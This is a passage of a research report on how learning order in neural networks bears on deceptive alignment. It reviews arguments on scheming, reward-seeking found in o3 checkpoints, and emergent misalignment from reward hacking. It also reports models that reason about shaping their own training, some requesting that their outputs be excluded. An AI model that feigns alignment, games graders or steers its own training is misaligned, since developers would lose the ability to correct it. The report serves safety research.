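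Retraining the last layer cannot supply a rule that the earlier layers never learned. It would have helped the networks of Tsoy and Konstantinov much less, because they had a perfect shortcut and developed only weak features for the photographs. Retraining also does not delete the shortcut, since the frozen neurons still compute it and another last layer could use it again.

The evidence for separate groups of neurons is clearest in the bit-string tasks, where the shortcut and the rule use different inputs. In image networks, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer once to predict the shortcut and once to predict the rule, and few neurons had large weights both times, which is evidence of separation in the last layer only.

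The first solution can also include parts of the rule. In another task, both the shortcut and the rule were functions that a network can learn one bit at a time, and the network learned parts of both together. This is a problem for methods that train a network briefly and treat its mistakes as the examples where the shortcut fails. On this task, the examples they selected overlapped poorly with the examples where it actually failed.

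### What learning order does to internal features

A feature that a network learns early can also take up more of its internal activity than a feature it learns later but equally well. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report two features through separate outputs, so the features did not compete to predict one label. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The networks learned the easy feature first but eventually reported both perfectly on new data.

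*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that at that point the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity, and the hard feature only about 5%. The easy feature's share had kept growing long after the network mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

To separate the effect of learning order from that of complexity, the 2024 study trained networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap in how much of the networks' activity each feature explained, but the easy feature soon overtook the hard one and still explained more at the end.

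Part of the remaining gap came from how the experimenters measured the hard feature. A network can compute parity through several different intermediate steps, and not all of the activity for those steps counts as activity for the final answer. When they counted all activity related to the four inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks trained on both features at once. Learning order therefore had a lasting effect, but it did not explain the whole difference.

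In one kind of image network, the feature learned first did not stay dominant. Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, to report an object's colour, texture and shape. The networks learned colour first and shape last, but shape soon took up more of their internal activity than colour. With two irrelevant objects added to each image, colour and texture took up more than shape. In convolutional networks without skip connections, colour dominated even with a single object.

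This does not mean that shape governed the ResNets' behaviour, because they had a separate output for each feature and learned to predict all three. The experiment therefore did not test whether they would favour colour or shape when they could use only one. The amount of activity devoted to a feature is a poor measure of how much a network's outputs depend on it.

The first solution can still affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the internal activity of networks that had already learned both the easy and the hard feature. The new label depended equally on both features. When both predicted it only weakly, the classifiers relied on them equally, but when both predicted it well, the classifiers strongly favoured the easy one. These features differed in complexity as well as learning order, so the result does not isolate the effect of learning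 one first.

### People and unfamiliar examples

People may also keep using a simple rule after they have learned a more complex one. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 people to sort drawings of bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one of these features was more accurate than guessing but misclassified some bees.

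Participants saw the same eight bees in 48 rounds, with feedback after each choice. They first learned the bees that fitted the simple rules and later those that did not, as did a small neural network trained on the same task. The experimenters then hid one feature of each bee and stopped giving feedback.

For this part, Rubruck and colleagues analysed 20 people. Their problem allowed a simple rule based on any one of the three features, and by then they had all outperformed such a rule. The more a person's choices during learning had matched the rule for one feature, the more they relied on that feature for the incomplete bees.

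The result fits the idea that an early rule remains available when the later one is hard to apply. But hiding a feature can make the full rule impossible to use, so falling back on a simpler one may be sensible. The measure of reliance was also averaged over the whole of learning, not just its early stages. The experimenters did not report how the neural networks handled incomplete bees.

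## Which of the two claims do arguments about deceptive alignment need?

Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could behave well throughout training while having a goal its developers did not intend. In deceptive alignment, also called scheming, the model behaves well because it expects this to serve that goal later, for example by preventing further training from changing the goal. Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compares the developers to an eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run an inherited company. Candidates who want to help, candidates who want to please the child, and schemers who want the company for their own purposes can all do well in the interview.

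An aligned model and a deceptive one could give the same outputs on every training example. Researchers try to predict which one training will produce, either from the order in which a model acquires its abilities and goals or from which finished model training favours.

### One illustration, two explanations

Cotra also describes a network that learns to recognise "thneebs" from examples that are all red and all the same shape. Given one new object with the right shape and another with the right colour, the network would probably pick the red one. Cotra explains that if training first finds a model that recognises redness, there is little pressure to replace it with one that recognises shape. This explanation combines the order claim with a claim that the first solution persists. Gradient starvation could explain that persistence.

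Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* borrows the example but explains it differently. Both rules do equally well in training, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler, easier for gradient descent to implement and favoured by the inductive biases. Inductive biases are the factors other than the data that make training favour one solution over another. This explanation relies mainly on the endpoint claim.

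The example describes a trained network, so it is evidence about where training ends, but it fits both explanations. To separate them, an experimenter could first teach a network to use shape, then continue training on data where colour and shape always agree. If the network switched to colour, colour's advantage could not come from having been learned first. When Shah and colleagues ran a test of this kind with simple and banded coordinates, training tended to move networks towards the simple feature, but the result still depended on the starting point.

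The preference may also depend on how developers prepare the data. A commenter on Hubinger's talk argues that image networks favour texture over shape because they are often trained on small random crops that don't preserve a consistent shape. With larger crops, they learn to use shape. Hubinger replied that what a network learns depends on both the data and the inductive biases.

### If the route matters

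Hubinger considers a scenario with high path dependence and one with low path dependence. Under low path dependence, similar training runs all end at essentially the same model.

In both scenarios, Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough that a model must fully understand what its developers want to do well. One game-playing agent learned to go right instead of looking for a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand edge. Its developers could correct this by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines that developers have corrected every such mistake they can find, which leaves models that all understand the intended goal but differ in why they pursue it.

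Under high path dependence, a model begins with proxy goals, such as going right, that usually lead to good performance. It also learns about the world and eventually about its own training. The outcome depends on the order in which its goals and this knowledge develop.

| Course of training | Resulting model | Hubinger's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies become perfect before the model understands its training | It has the intended goal itself | Very unlikely, because knowledge of the world improves at the same time |
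| The model understands its training first, and its proxies give way to a pointer to its own concept of the intended goal | It tries to find out what the developers want and do it | More likely, but the pointer needs many corrections |
| The model understands its training first, and its proxies become long-term goals | It is deceptively aligned | Most likely, because one short change gives very good performance |

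In the last route, a model that wants coins in the current episode (one round of training) loses reward, the score that training tries to raise, whenever getting coins conflicts with the developers' wishes. If it instead wants coins for all time, and knows that training could change it, it has a reason to do exactly what the developers want for now. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. From then on, it would behave the same in training whether it wanted coins or stamps, so gradient descent can no longer raise the reward by changing the goal.

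This argument requires that a network acquire proxy goals, an understanding of the intended goal and awareness of training in a particular order, and that the early goal persist. It does not require that networks learn simple solutions before complex ones. An experiment in which a network learns averages before covariances is not evidence for either requirement.

### Four precursors in a safer order

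Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also argues from the order in which a model learns things, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Deceptive alignment requires four properties: goal-directed behaviour, goals that extend beyond the current episode, an understanding of the intended goal, and awareness of being in training. Language models first learn to predict text, which teaches them what following instructions and behaving ethically mean. Wheaton argues that this stage puts little pressure on them to develop long-term goals or awareness of their training. When developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions, training only has to connect its behaviour to concepts it already has.

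This argument depends largely on the errors a model makes before it can deceive. Until then, the model loses reward wherever its proxy goal conflicts with the intended one, and gradient descent corrects the goal. The theory of deceptive alignment assumes that such conflicts occur, because a model whose proxy always gave the right behaviour would have no need to pretend. The early solution therefore fails on some of the training data, like a shortcut with exceptions. Once the model starts to pretend, the errors disappear even though the goal remains, so the outcome depends on how much gradient descent has corrected the goal by then.

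Wheaton also doubts that their role in deception would lead gradient descent to create the missing properties. Long-term goals and knowledge of its training help a model deceive only if it has both. This dependence alone might only delay deception. In the two-layer linear network described earlier, each of the two weights is useless without the other, yet both grow from tiny starting values.

A stronger objection is that a goal may have to extend far enough into the future before pretending becomes worthwhile. Extending it only slightly may distract the model from its current task, so the first small steps towards a long-term goal could lower the reward. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers this a relatively strong objection to the change from "coins in this episode" to "coins for all time". But he does not rely on it, because a network with so many parameters may offer a gradual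 route.

One objection to Wheaton's order is that awareness could come early, since a model that predicts text about machine learning must learn how training works. The model would still have to realise that this applies to itself, but Carlsmith thinks a capable pre-trained model might be close to that realisation, which would leave little time for correction. A later commenter on Hubinger's talk wrote that recent work on models' awareness of being evaluated seems to support Hubinger's prediction that models would come to understand their situation.

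Long-term goals could also develop for reasons unrelated to deception, since developers want models that can carry out long projects. Carlsmith adds that attempts to make models harmless may already give them concerns that extend beyond the episode, as when a model refuses to help build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for decades. But Wheaton expects developers to begin with shorter tasks, which would give the model time to adopt the intended goal before it develops long-term goals.

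A model can also understand the intended goal early without adopting it, and a deceptive model could use that understanding to imitate an aligned one. Wheaton replies that if a model understands the intended goal while its own goals are still forming, there is no reason for training to produce a separate proxy goal. The understanding need not be accurate, because a model that pursues what it mistakenly takes to be the intended goal has no reason to hide anything, and its mistakes can still be corrected.

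The disagreement is mostly about fine-tuning. Hubinger also guesses that training on text prediction alone will not produce deceptive models, because prediction is a simple goal to learn. He expects the right proxies to be harder to learn when developers train a model to pursue something more complex, such as human approval.

### If only the final model matters

Under low path dependence, the order of these developments does not matter. Hubinger compares the finished models by two properties, simplicity and speed. Simplicity is the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights implement. Speed is how little computation the algorithm needs when it runs. He divides the length of the code into three parts:

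$$K = K_{\text{world}} + K_{\text{planning}} + K_{\text{goal}}$$

Every successful model needs about the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan, so only the last term, $K_{\text{goal}}$, differs. An aligned model has to specify the intended goal or a reliable way of finding it. A deceptive model can have whichever long-term goal is simplest, because it works out the intended behaviour when it runs. As developers train models on more complex goals, $K_{\text{goal}}$ rises for the aligned model but not for the deceptive one.

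Speed favours the aligned model, because it can start on the task at once. A deceptive model first has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do what the developers want.

This argument does need a strong form of the endpoint claim. Training must favour short code strongly enough to determine the result, and the deceptive model must have the shorter code. Evidence that training favours a small weight norm or functions made of few straight pieces does not establish this, because those are different measures of simplicity.

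Another comment on Hubinger's talk questions whether the deceptive model is simpler. The deceptive model pursues the intended goal as a means to something else, so it must represent that goal. An aligned model could use the same representation as its own goal. The two models would then differ only in which concept guides their choices.

### How much simpler, and how much slower?

Carlsmith makes the same point and estimates the size of the difference. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. On average, each concept then takes at most

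$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10{,}000} = 10^6$$

parameters, or one millionth of the model. That would be roughly the most a deceptive model could save by not representing honesty at all. If it represents honesty anyway, it saves only on the pointer that selects which concept to pursue. With $2^{50}$ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters.

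For speed, he imagines a network that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If reasoning from a long-term goal to "do well in training" takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the network's steps.

| Difference between the models | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Deceptive model's saving if it need not represent the intended goal | At most 0.0001% of parameters |
| Deceptive model's saving if both models represent the goal | At most 0.000000005% of parameters |
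| Deceptive model's extra reasoning | 0.1% of sequential computation |

Parameters and computation are different resources, so these percentages alone do not show which effect is larger. For the two effects to balance, a given share of the parameters would have to matter 1,000 times as much as the same share of computation on the first estimate, and 20 million times as much on the second. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange to expect this, so he guesses that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity. A deceptive model may also have to keep checking whether it could escape human control, which would take more computation.

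He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The disadvantage might be much smaller for a model that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or remember its decision to play along. But once the conclusion "do well in training" is stored in the weights, training might keep it and remove the deceptive goal that led to it.

Carlsmith also separates two ways that simplicity and speed can affect the result. They may free resources that the model uses to earn more reward, or training may favour simple or fast models even when the reward is the same. Only the second concerns the endpoint claim. If the extra reasoning makes a deceptive model perform slightly worse, the reward itself favours the aligned one, much as exceptions favour the intended rule over a shortcut.

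A strong preference for simple goals would also have the odd consequence that a deceptive model should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to its training. Carlsmith's example is a model that learned to collect gold coins but whose goal is to maximise the amount of hydrogen. He is sceptical of such predictions.

### When the two arguments conflict

Carlsmith separates arguments about the path of training from arguments about the final model, but he avoids the term "path dependence" because it combines several questions, including whether a different random start would change the result and whether the result depends on training having to build the model step by step. A result can be the same from every random start and still depend on the path training took. Scimeca and colleagues' networks preferred colour from all ten random starts, but each may have ended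 there because it learned colour first.

Carlsmith thinks the two kinds of argument support opposite conclusions. A direct comparison of finished models favours those that do not scheme. He thinks scheming is most likely to arise if training happens to produce a suitable long-term goal early and the model then stays at a local optimum, where no small change improves the reward. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level, knows its situation and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

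Hubinger estimates a probability of about 90% that deceptive alignment will eventually appear if developers scale up reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments without limit. These estimates cannot be compared directly, because they concern different models and different amounts of training. In a later post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger is positive about the alignment of current models but still very worried about future ones.

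If enough training always produced the model preferred at the end, it would not matter which model was learned first. Carlsmith describes how training could turn an early schemer into a model that just seeks reward, because such a model is faster. If simplicity mattered more than speed, training could instead turn a reward-seeking model into a schemer.

This makes it hard to combine the strongest parts of both arguments for deception. In one, a deceptive model's goal survives because it no longer affects performance, while in the other, training favours simple goals even when performance is equal. But if training keeps simplifying the goal, the original goal does not survive, and a model that predicts this has less reason to protect it by pretending to be aligned.

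Weight decay can change a model in ways that don't affect its performance, as it did in the regression model at the start of the report. Hubinger allows for this when he says that updates stop affecting the goal "except for regularization updates", which include weight decay. Carlsmith adds that the goal might drift among many alternatives that would all lead the model to scheme.

### What the experiments can settle

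Suppose that an aligned model with parameters $\theta_A$ and a deceptive one with parameters $\theta_D$ give identical outputs on all the training data. Their losses are then equal. With weight decay, the quantity that training minimises differs between them by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|\theta_D\|^2 - \|\theta_A\|^2\right)$$

The sign depends on which model needs the larger weights, and none of the experiments described so far measured this for two motives. Knowing the sign would still not tell us which model training produces, because training might not be able to get from one to the other. Chen and colleagues' networks never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon had the lower loss.

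Experiments in which a shortcut fails on some examples are relevant to the period before a model can deceive. They support Wheaton's view that errors can cause a proxy to be replaced, but Chou and Hoang's models show that this can take a long time or never happen. After a model begins to deceive, a shortcut with no exceptions is the better comparison, and Truong and Truong's network never abandoned such a shortcut. However, their experiment does not show whether an aligned or a deceptive motive would take the shortcut's place.

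Hubinger cites grokking as evidence of low path dependence, because the network eventually finds the exact algorithm regardless of what it did earlier. Varma and colleagues' results make this less clear, because the amount of data their networks needed depended on the starting point. Carlsmith points out that even if training reliably reaches one algorithm, the reason could be the order in which it built the parts.

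Grokking shows that a network can switch to a solution with a smaller weight norm late in training, but which solution has the smaller norm depends on the task and the data. In ungrokking, memorisation had the smaller norm. To apply this to deception, we would need to know whether honest or deceptive motives require a smaller weight norm in a real model.

We therefore can't infer a model's final motives from its early ones without a separate reason to expect them to last. A model could lose the good motives it started with, as some transformers lost in-context learning, or abandon a bad proxy, as other transformers abandoned a shortcut. Comparing checkpoints can reveal when behaviour changes, but it would not distinguish between models that have different motives and behave the same way.

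### The best reply on each side

People who expect deception can reply that more correction may not help once deception has begun. If developers catch a model deceiving them and train against it, gradient descent could replace the model's goal or make the model more careful about when to act on it. Hubinger thinks the second is more likely because it is a smaller change. Shah and colleagues' networks did something comparable when they memorised the exceptions to a simple feature and kept using that feature. Hubinger therefore wants developers to examine a model's proxies early, before it has any reason to hide them.

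Sceptics can reply that early training already pushes a model towards the intended goal. By the time the model can deceive, slightly correcting its goal may require less change than building a long-term plan to deceive. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but notes that so many long-term goals would lead to scheming that one of them might be closer to the model's existing goal than the intended goal is.

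The number of such goals need not be decisive either. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ deceptive goals for every aligned one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run has many more. But those steps would select an aligned goal only if something in training favored one. Training could favor an aligned goal because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning, and Carlsmith suggests that developers could make this a greater disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure.

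Hubinger doubts that developers could favour speed enough without losing too much performance. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that fitted the training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. He concludes that real-world patterns tend to be simple to describe but not fast to compute, so a model trained to be fast would generalise less well.

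## What can early checkpoints of a language model tell us about its final dispositions?

Researchers usually have one training run of a large language model and a series of checkpoints from it. They cannot repeat the run dozens of times to see how often the model ends with each possible goal. Much of the run is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a program called a grader scores each attempt. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both dispositions earn the same score.

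### Following the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a conflict test for this case by changing a model's beliefs. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy shows the behaviour that the grader rewards in its documents, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

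The documents have to describe both sides. In early trials that described only one, models assumed that everyone else agreed with it. For example, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership was trained on documents in which EU law favoured a coding style, and it concluded that the leadership must favour that style too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was also unreliable, because some models treated it as a trap. To check the final method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

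They then tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model must either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to complete a task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

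At the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second. At the late checkpoint, they were 68 times as high. The late model's honesty therefore depended heavily on its belief about what would earn reward, and this dependence was only weakly visible at the early checkpoint.

Højmark and colleagues also measured preferences for harmless coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 evaluations. On average, later checkpoints more strongly favored the grader's preferred style over that of users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers. A growing tendency to follow whatever the documents described would not explain that difference.

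The change might not have shown up in a count of how often the model mentioned graders. In a separate set of tests, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% and 32% of transcripts.

These results do not show why the disposition changed. If the grader sometimes rewarded answers that users would not want, the model lost reward by following users' wishes, so training directly selected against that disposition. If the grader always rewarded the intended behaviour, something else must have favoured following the grader. Only the second case would be relevant to the endpoint claim.

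The change may also be specific to some training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

### How a rare trait can spread

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They confirmed the framework in experiments with several RL pipelines and models.

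An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, explores the hypothesis that more varied RL makes models more likely to start seeking reward. In it, a model attempts each task either by reasoning about the grader or by using a skill specific to that task. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and the model gets better at whichever approach it uses. What it learns in one environment (a type of training task) partly carries over to others.

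Suppose a fraction $c$ of each improvement carries over to every other environment. If $N$ environments share a fixed amount of training $T$ equally, the improvement in each is proportional to

$$\frac{T}{N}\big(1+c(N-1)\big)$$

With one environment, the effective training in that environment is $T$ for any $c$. With 100, a skill that does not carry over between environments gets only 1% of $T$ in each, while a strategy with $c = 0.5$ gets 50.5%. Varied training slows the learning of both, but it slows the environment-specific skill far more.

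In the toy model's simulations, reward-seeking became more common as training grew more varied, provided that it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the specific skills. If it was rarer at the start, training had to be more varied for it to become dominant. These results depend on strong assumptions, including that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader does not help a model that does think about it. A commenter argues that if reward-seeking works only on top of the specific skill, the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments to test the toy model but reports none.

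A trait that spreads in this way can be hard to detect early on. In the simplest models of selection, a trait's odds are multiplied by the same factor over each equal stretch of training, as long as its reward advantage stays constant. Suppose a model starts out reasoning about its grader in 0.1% of attempts, and the odds grow by a factor of 2.7 every 1,000 steps. The share is still below 0.3% at step 1,000, but it passes 50% at about step 7,000 and reaches 95% at step 10,000.

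A model's weights may help predict its final dispositions earlier than its behaviour does. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that one dominant pattern in the weight changes accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and that this pattern develops almost linearly during RL. Extrapolating from early checkpoints sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

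Weights can change steadily while behaviour changes suddenly, as in the example above, where the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line. Researchers could therefore extrapolate the weights and run a conflict test on the resulting model, which might reveal a disposition that the early model rarely shows. But the study measured reasoning ability, and the same pattern in the weights may not also account for a model's dispositions.

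### When reward hacking leads to wider misalignment

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model might end a program before its tests can run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks during RL also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. They first trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents describing three hacks, then trained them by RL on programming tasks where the hacks worked. In Anthropic's experiment, training on documents alone had not increased misalignment, so the increase came during the later RL stage. In the replication, two of the four models became more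 misaligned after training on the documents, before any RL.

In Anthropic's study, a checkpoint taken between the two stages would therefore have looked no worse than the original model and shown no sign of the later change. In the replication, a checkpoint taken at the same point would already have shown some misalignment in two of the models, although one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, then failed to learn the hacks during RL.

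Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Two runs of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, differing only in random seed, gave misaligned responses 65% and 39% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague. Their overall misalignment scores were much lower, at 12.8% and 10.0%. A comparison run in which the hacks did not work also became slightly more misaligned, so hacking may not explain the whole increase.

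Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint in only one run. For the other runs, they chose a checkpoint just after hacking peaked, so most of their results do not show whether the misalignment lasted. It might not have lasted, since one larger Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped within a single run.

Changes can also come early within a stage. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about reward hacking and found that most of the change in its hacking rate came in the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. An early checkpoint would have been a good predictor of the hacking rate at the end of document training, but it could not have shown whether the change would last through the RL that followed.

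### General or narrow misalignment

Misalignment can spread without RL or reward hacking. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes language models, some with only half a billion parameters, that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. A model could fit such examples by learning to behave badly only on that kind of question, or by becoming harmful in general. The general solution is arguably simpler, because it does not have to specify when to be harmful.

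To test whether training prefers the general solution, researchers need to compare it with a narrow one that fits the same examples. Soligo, Turner and colleagues did this and found that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow task, according to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*.

A lower loss means that the two solutions did not fit the data equally well, so it does not by itself establish the endpoint claim. The lower loss might still reflect a difference in efficiency, like the one between the two circuits in grokking, if the general solution reaches the same confidence with a smaller change to the weights. A fair comparison of efficiency would measure each solution's loss after weight changes of equal size.

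Stability is separate from efficiency, since a general solution could have one without the other. Researchers can measure stability by making small random changes to the weights and seeing how much the loss rises, much as Carroll and colleagues did to estimate the complexity of in-context learning. If the narrow solution's loss rises faster than the general solution's, random variation in training is more likely to disturb the narrow solution.

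*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides indirect evidence from 29 learning-rate schedules, all tested with one model and one type of data. No schedule improved general alignment without increasing the training loss. A narrow solution that fits equally well may therefore be hard to reach, but these tests cannot show that none exists.

How far misalignment spreads also depends on the data. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds that misalignment appears more readily when the test questions are similar in underlying structure to the training examples, so generality may be a matter of degree. None of this evidence shows which solution a model learns first.

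### How an early disposition might persist

RL can strengthen a disposition just because the model already has it. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" and uses it to study how a model's dispositions before RL affect the result. A simple case shows how it can work. Let a model choose strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$, which depends on an adjustable score $z_i$ through the softmax function. If strategy $i$ earns reward $R_i$ and the average reward is $\bar R$, then gradient training on the reward gives

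$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

The factor $p_i$ gives common strategies larger updates. Suppose a model starts by using three strategies in 10%, 5% and 85% of attempts. The first two always succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the third always fails and earns 0. By the time the model succeeds in 90% of attempts, it uses the first strategy in about 79% and the second in about 11%. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 7:1, although both earn the same reward. If one strategy is honest and the other seeks reward, whichever is more common at the start of RL has a lasting advantage.

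This works only while the model still fails sometimes. Some RL methods compare a group of attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the average. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the task produces no update, whatever disposition led to them. Golechha and colleagues' training program skipped such groups. Those tasks therefore don't correct a disposition that always earns full reward, though updates from other tasks may still change it.

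A model could also preserve a disposition deliberately, as in theoretical arguments about scheming. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found relevant reasoning in transcripts of standard tests. The language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considered that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely in future, and it took this into account when deciding how to act in what it believed was training. The tasks mentioned neither training nor future models.

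In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to reason that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to protect them. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed during RL from earlier reasoning about graders and rewards. If so, it would not help explain how a disposition survived the earlier stages of training.

OpenAI has also described this reasoning in an internal model during RL. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes reasoned about the risk but went ahead anyway. In other cases, it wrote requests for its output to be left out of training or given a negative reward.

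These transcripts show that models can reason about how training will change them. To show that an early disposition lasts because of this reasoning, researchers would need to find the disposition before the reasoning appears, then show that the reasoning changes the model's actions and that those actions change the training updates. They could test the last two steps by training one copy of the model with the attempts that contain this reasoning and another without them.

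### What 30 runs would tell us

Suppose a developer sees a model using a shortcut early in training and wants to know how likely it is to use the shortcut at the end. Suppose too that 30 similar runs all used the shortcut early, and that 23 later abandoned it, as in Chou and Hoang's experiment on the parity of a sum. Every run that kept the shortcut showed it early, but so did every run that abandoned it. By Bayes' rule,

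$$P(\text{ends on shortcut} \mid \text{shortcut early}) = \frac{1 \times \frac{7}{30}}{1 \times \frac{7}{30} + 1 \times \frac{23}{30}} = \frac{7}{30} \approx 23\%$$

This chance is the same as it was before the developer looked. The early checkpoint correctly shows what the model is doing, but it provides no evidence about which group the run belongs to.

An early sign helps predict whether a model will keep a shortcut only if its frequency differs between runs that keep the shortcut and runs that abandon it. Suppose that seven of 30 runs kept the shortcut, and that a measurement at the same early checkpoint was high in six of those seven and in four of the other 23. A high reading would raise the chance of ending on the shortcut from 23% to 60%, and a low reading would reduce it to 5%. To find such a measurement, researchers need to follow many runs to the end and then check it on new runs,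 because with only 30 runs some measurements will separate the groups by luck.

The 23% figure is uncertain. If the 30 runs are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 12% to 41%. The figure also applies only to similar models. None of Chou and Hoang's smallest models abandoned the shortcut when it was 90% reliable, so the same early observation in one of them would have implied a close to 100% chance of keeping it.

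For a large language model, developers may have no comparable training runs. They can use a figure from smaller models, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the larger model will behave like the smaller ones.

### Tests that would support an inference

Running the same conflict test at many checkpoints would show when a disposition appears, strengthens or disappears. Two checkpoints may not be enough. In the o3 study, the gap on the honesty test could have grown steadily or jumped just before the last checkpoint. Late checkpoints may also be harder to interpret. By the end of capabilities-focused RL, a model's reasoning about grading was so elaborate that OpenAI struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Changing a model's beliefs through documents may help, because the prompt then reveals less about the test. But no conflict test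 can distinguish two motives that lead to the same answer on every example in it.

Training with several random seeds would show whether similar runs end with similar dispositions. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own rewards. The resulting models all differed somewhat. Some claimed to have feelings, while others produced strings of hyphenated words. Letting the model choose its own rewards may have amplified small early differences, so ordinary RL might give more uniform results.

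A few seeds can easily miss a less common outcome. If one run in five ends badly, five seeds will all look fine 33% of the time, and 20 seeds about 1% of the time. Agreement between seeds also does not rule out an effect of learning order.

Training a model past the usual stopping point tests whether a disposition is still changing. If the disposition disappears, the usual stopping point was too early to show where training leads. If it survives, researchers know only that it lasts at least that long with those settings. They should keep the data and learning rate the same at first, because lowering the learning rate could stop the model from changing and look like convergence. The extra training matters less for judging a released model, because users get the checkpoint that the developers kept.

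The most direct way to separate order from preference is to vary which disposition comes first. Researchers could take one model that follows users and another that follows the grader, then train both further on the same tasks, chosen so that either disposition leads to the same behaviour. If both models end up following the grader, training favours that disposition regardless of which came first. If each keeps its original disposition, order matters. Both dispositions must earn equal reward on these tasks, because otherwise the experiment measures which one performs better. A disposition added by brief fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than one that developed over a long run, so a model that loses it might have kept a more deeply learned version.

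Researchers can also remove a constraint and see how the model changes. For narrow misalignment, they could penalise a model for changing its answers to unrelated questions while it learns the harmful examples, then remove the penalty and continue training on the same examples. If the model becomes harmful in general, the penalty was keeping its harmful behaviour narrow. Measuring the loss throughout would help explain the change. A falling loss would mean that the general solution fits the examples better, while a constant loss would suggest that training favours the general solution even though both fit equally well.

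Many RL runs already penalize the model for moving too far from the starting model's output probabilities. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, models trained with a stronger penalty became less misaligned, and they more often hacked the tests while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Removing the penalty partway through training would test whether it was only holding the misalignment back. If the model did not drift afterward, though, it could be stuck, and a model trained without the penalty from the beginning might still end up somewhere else.
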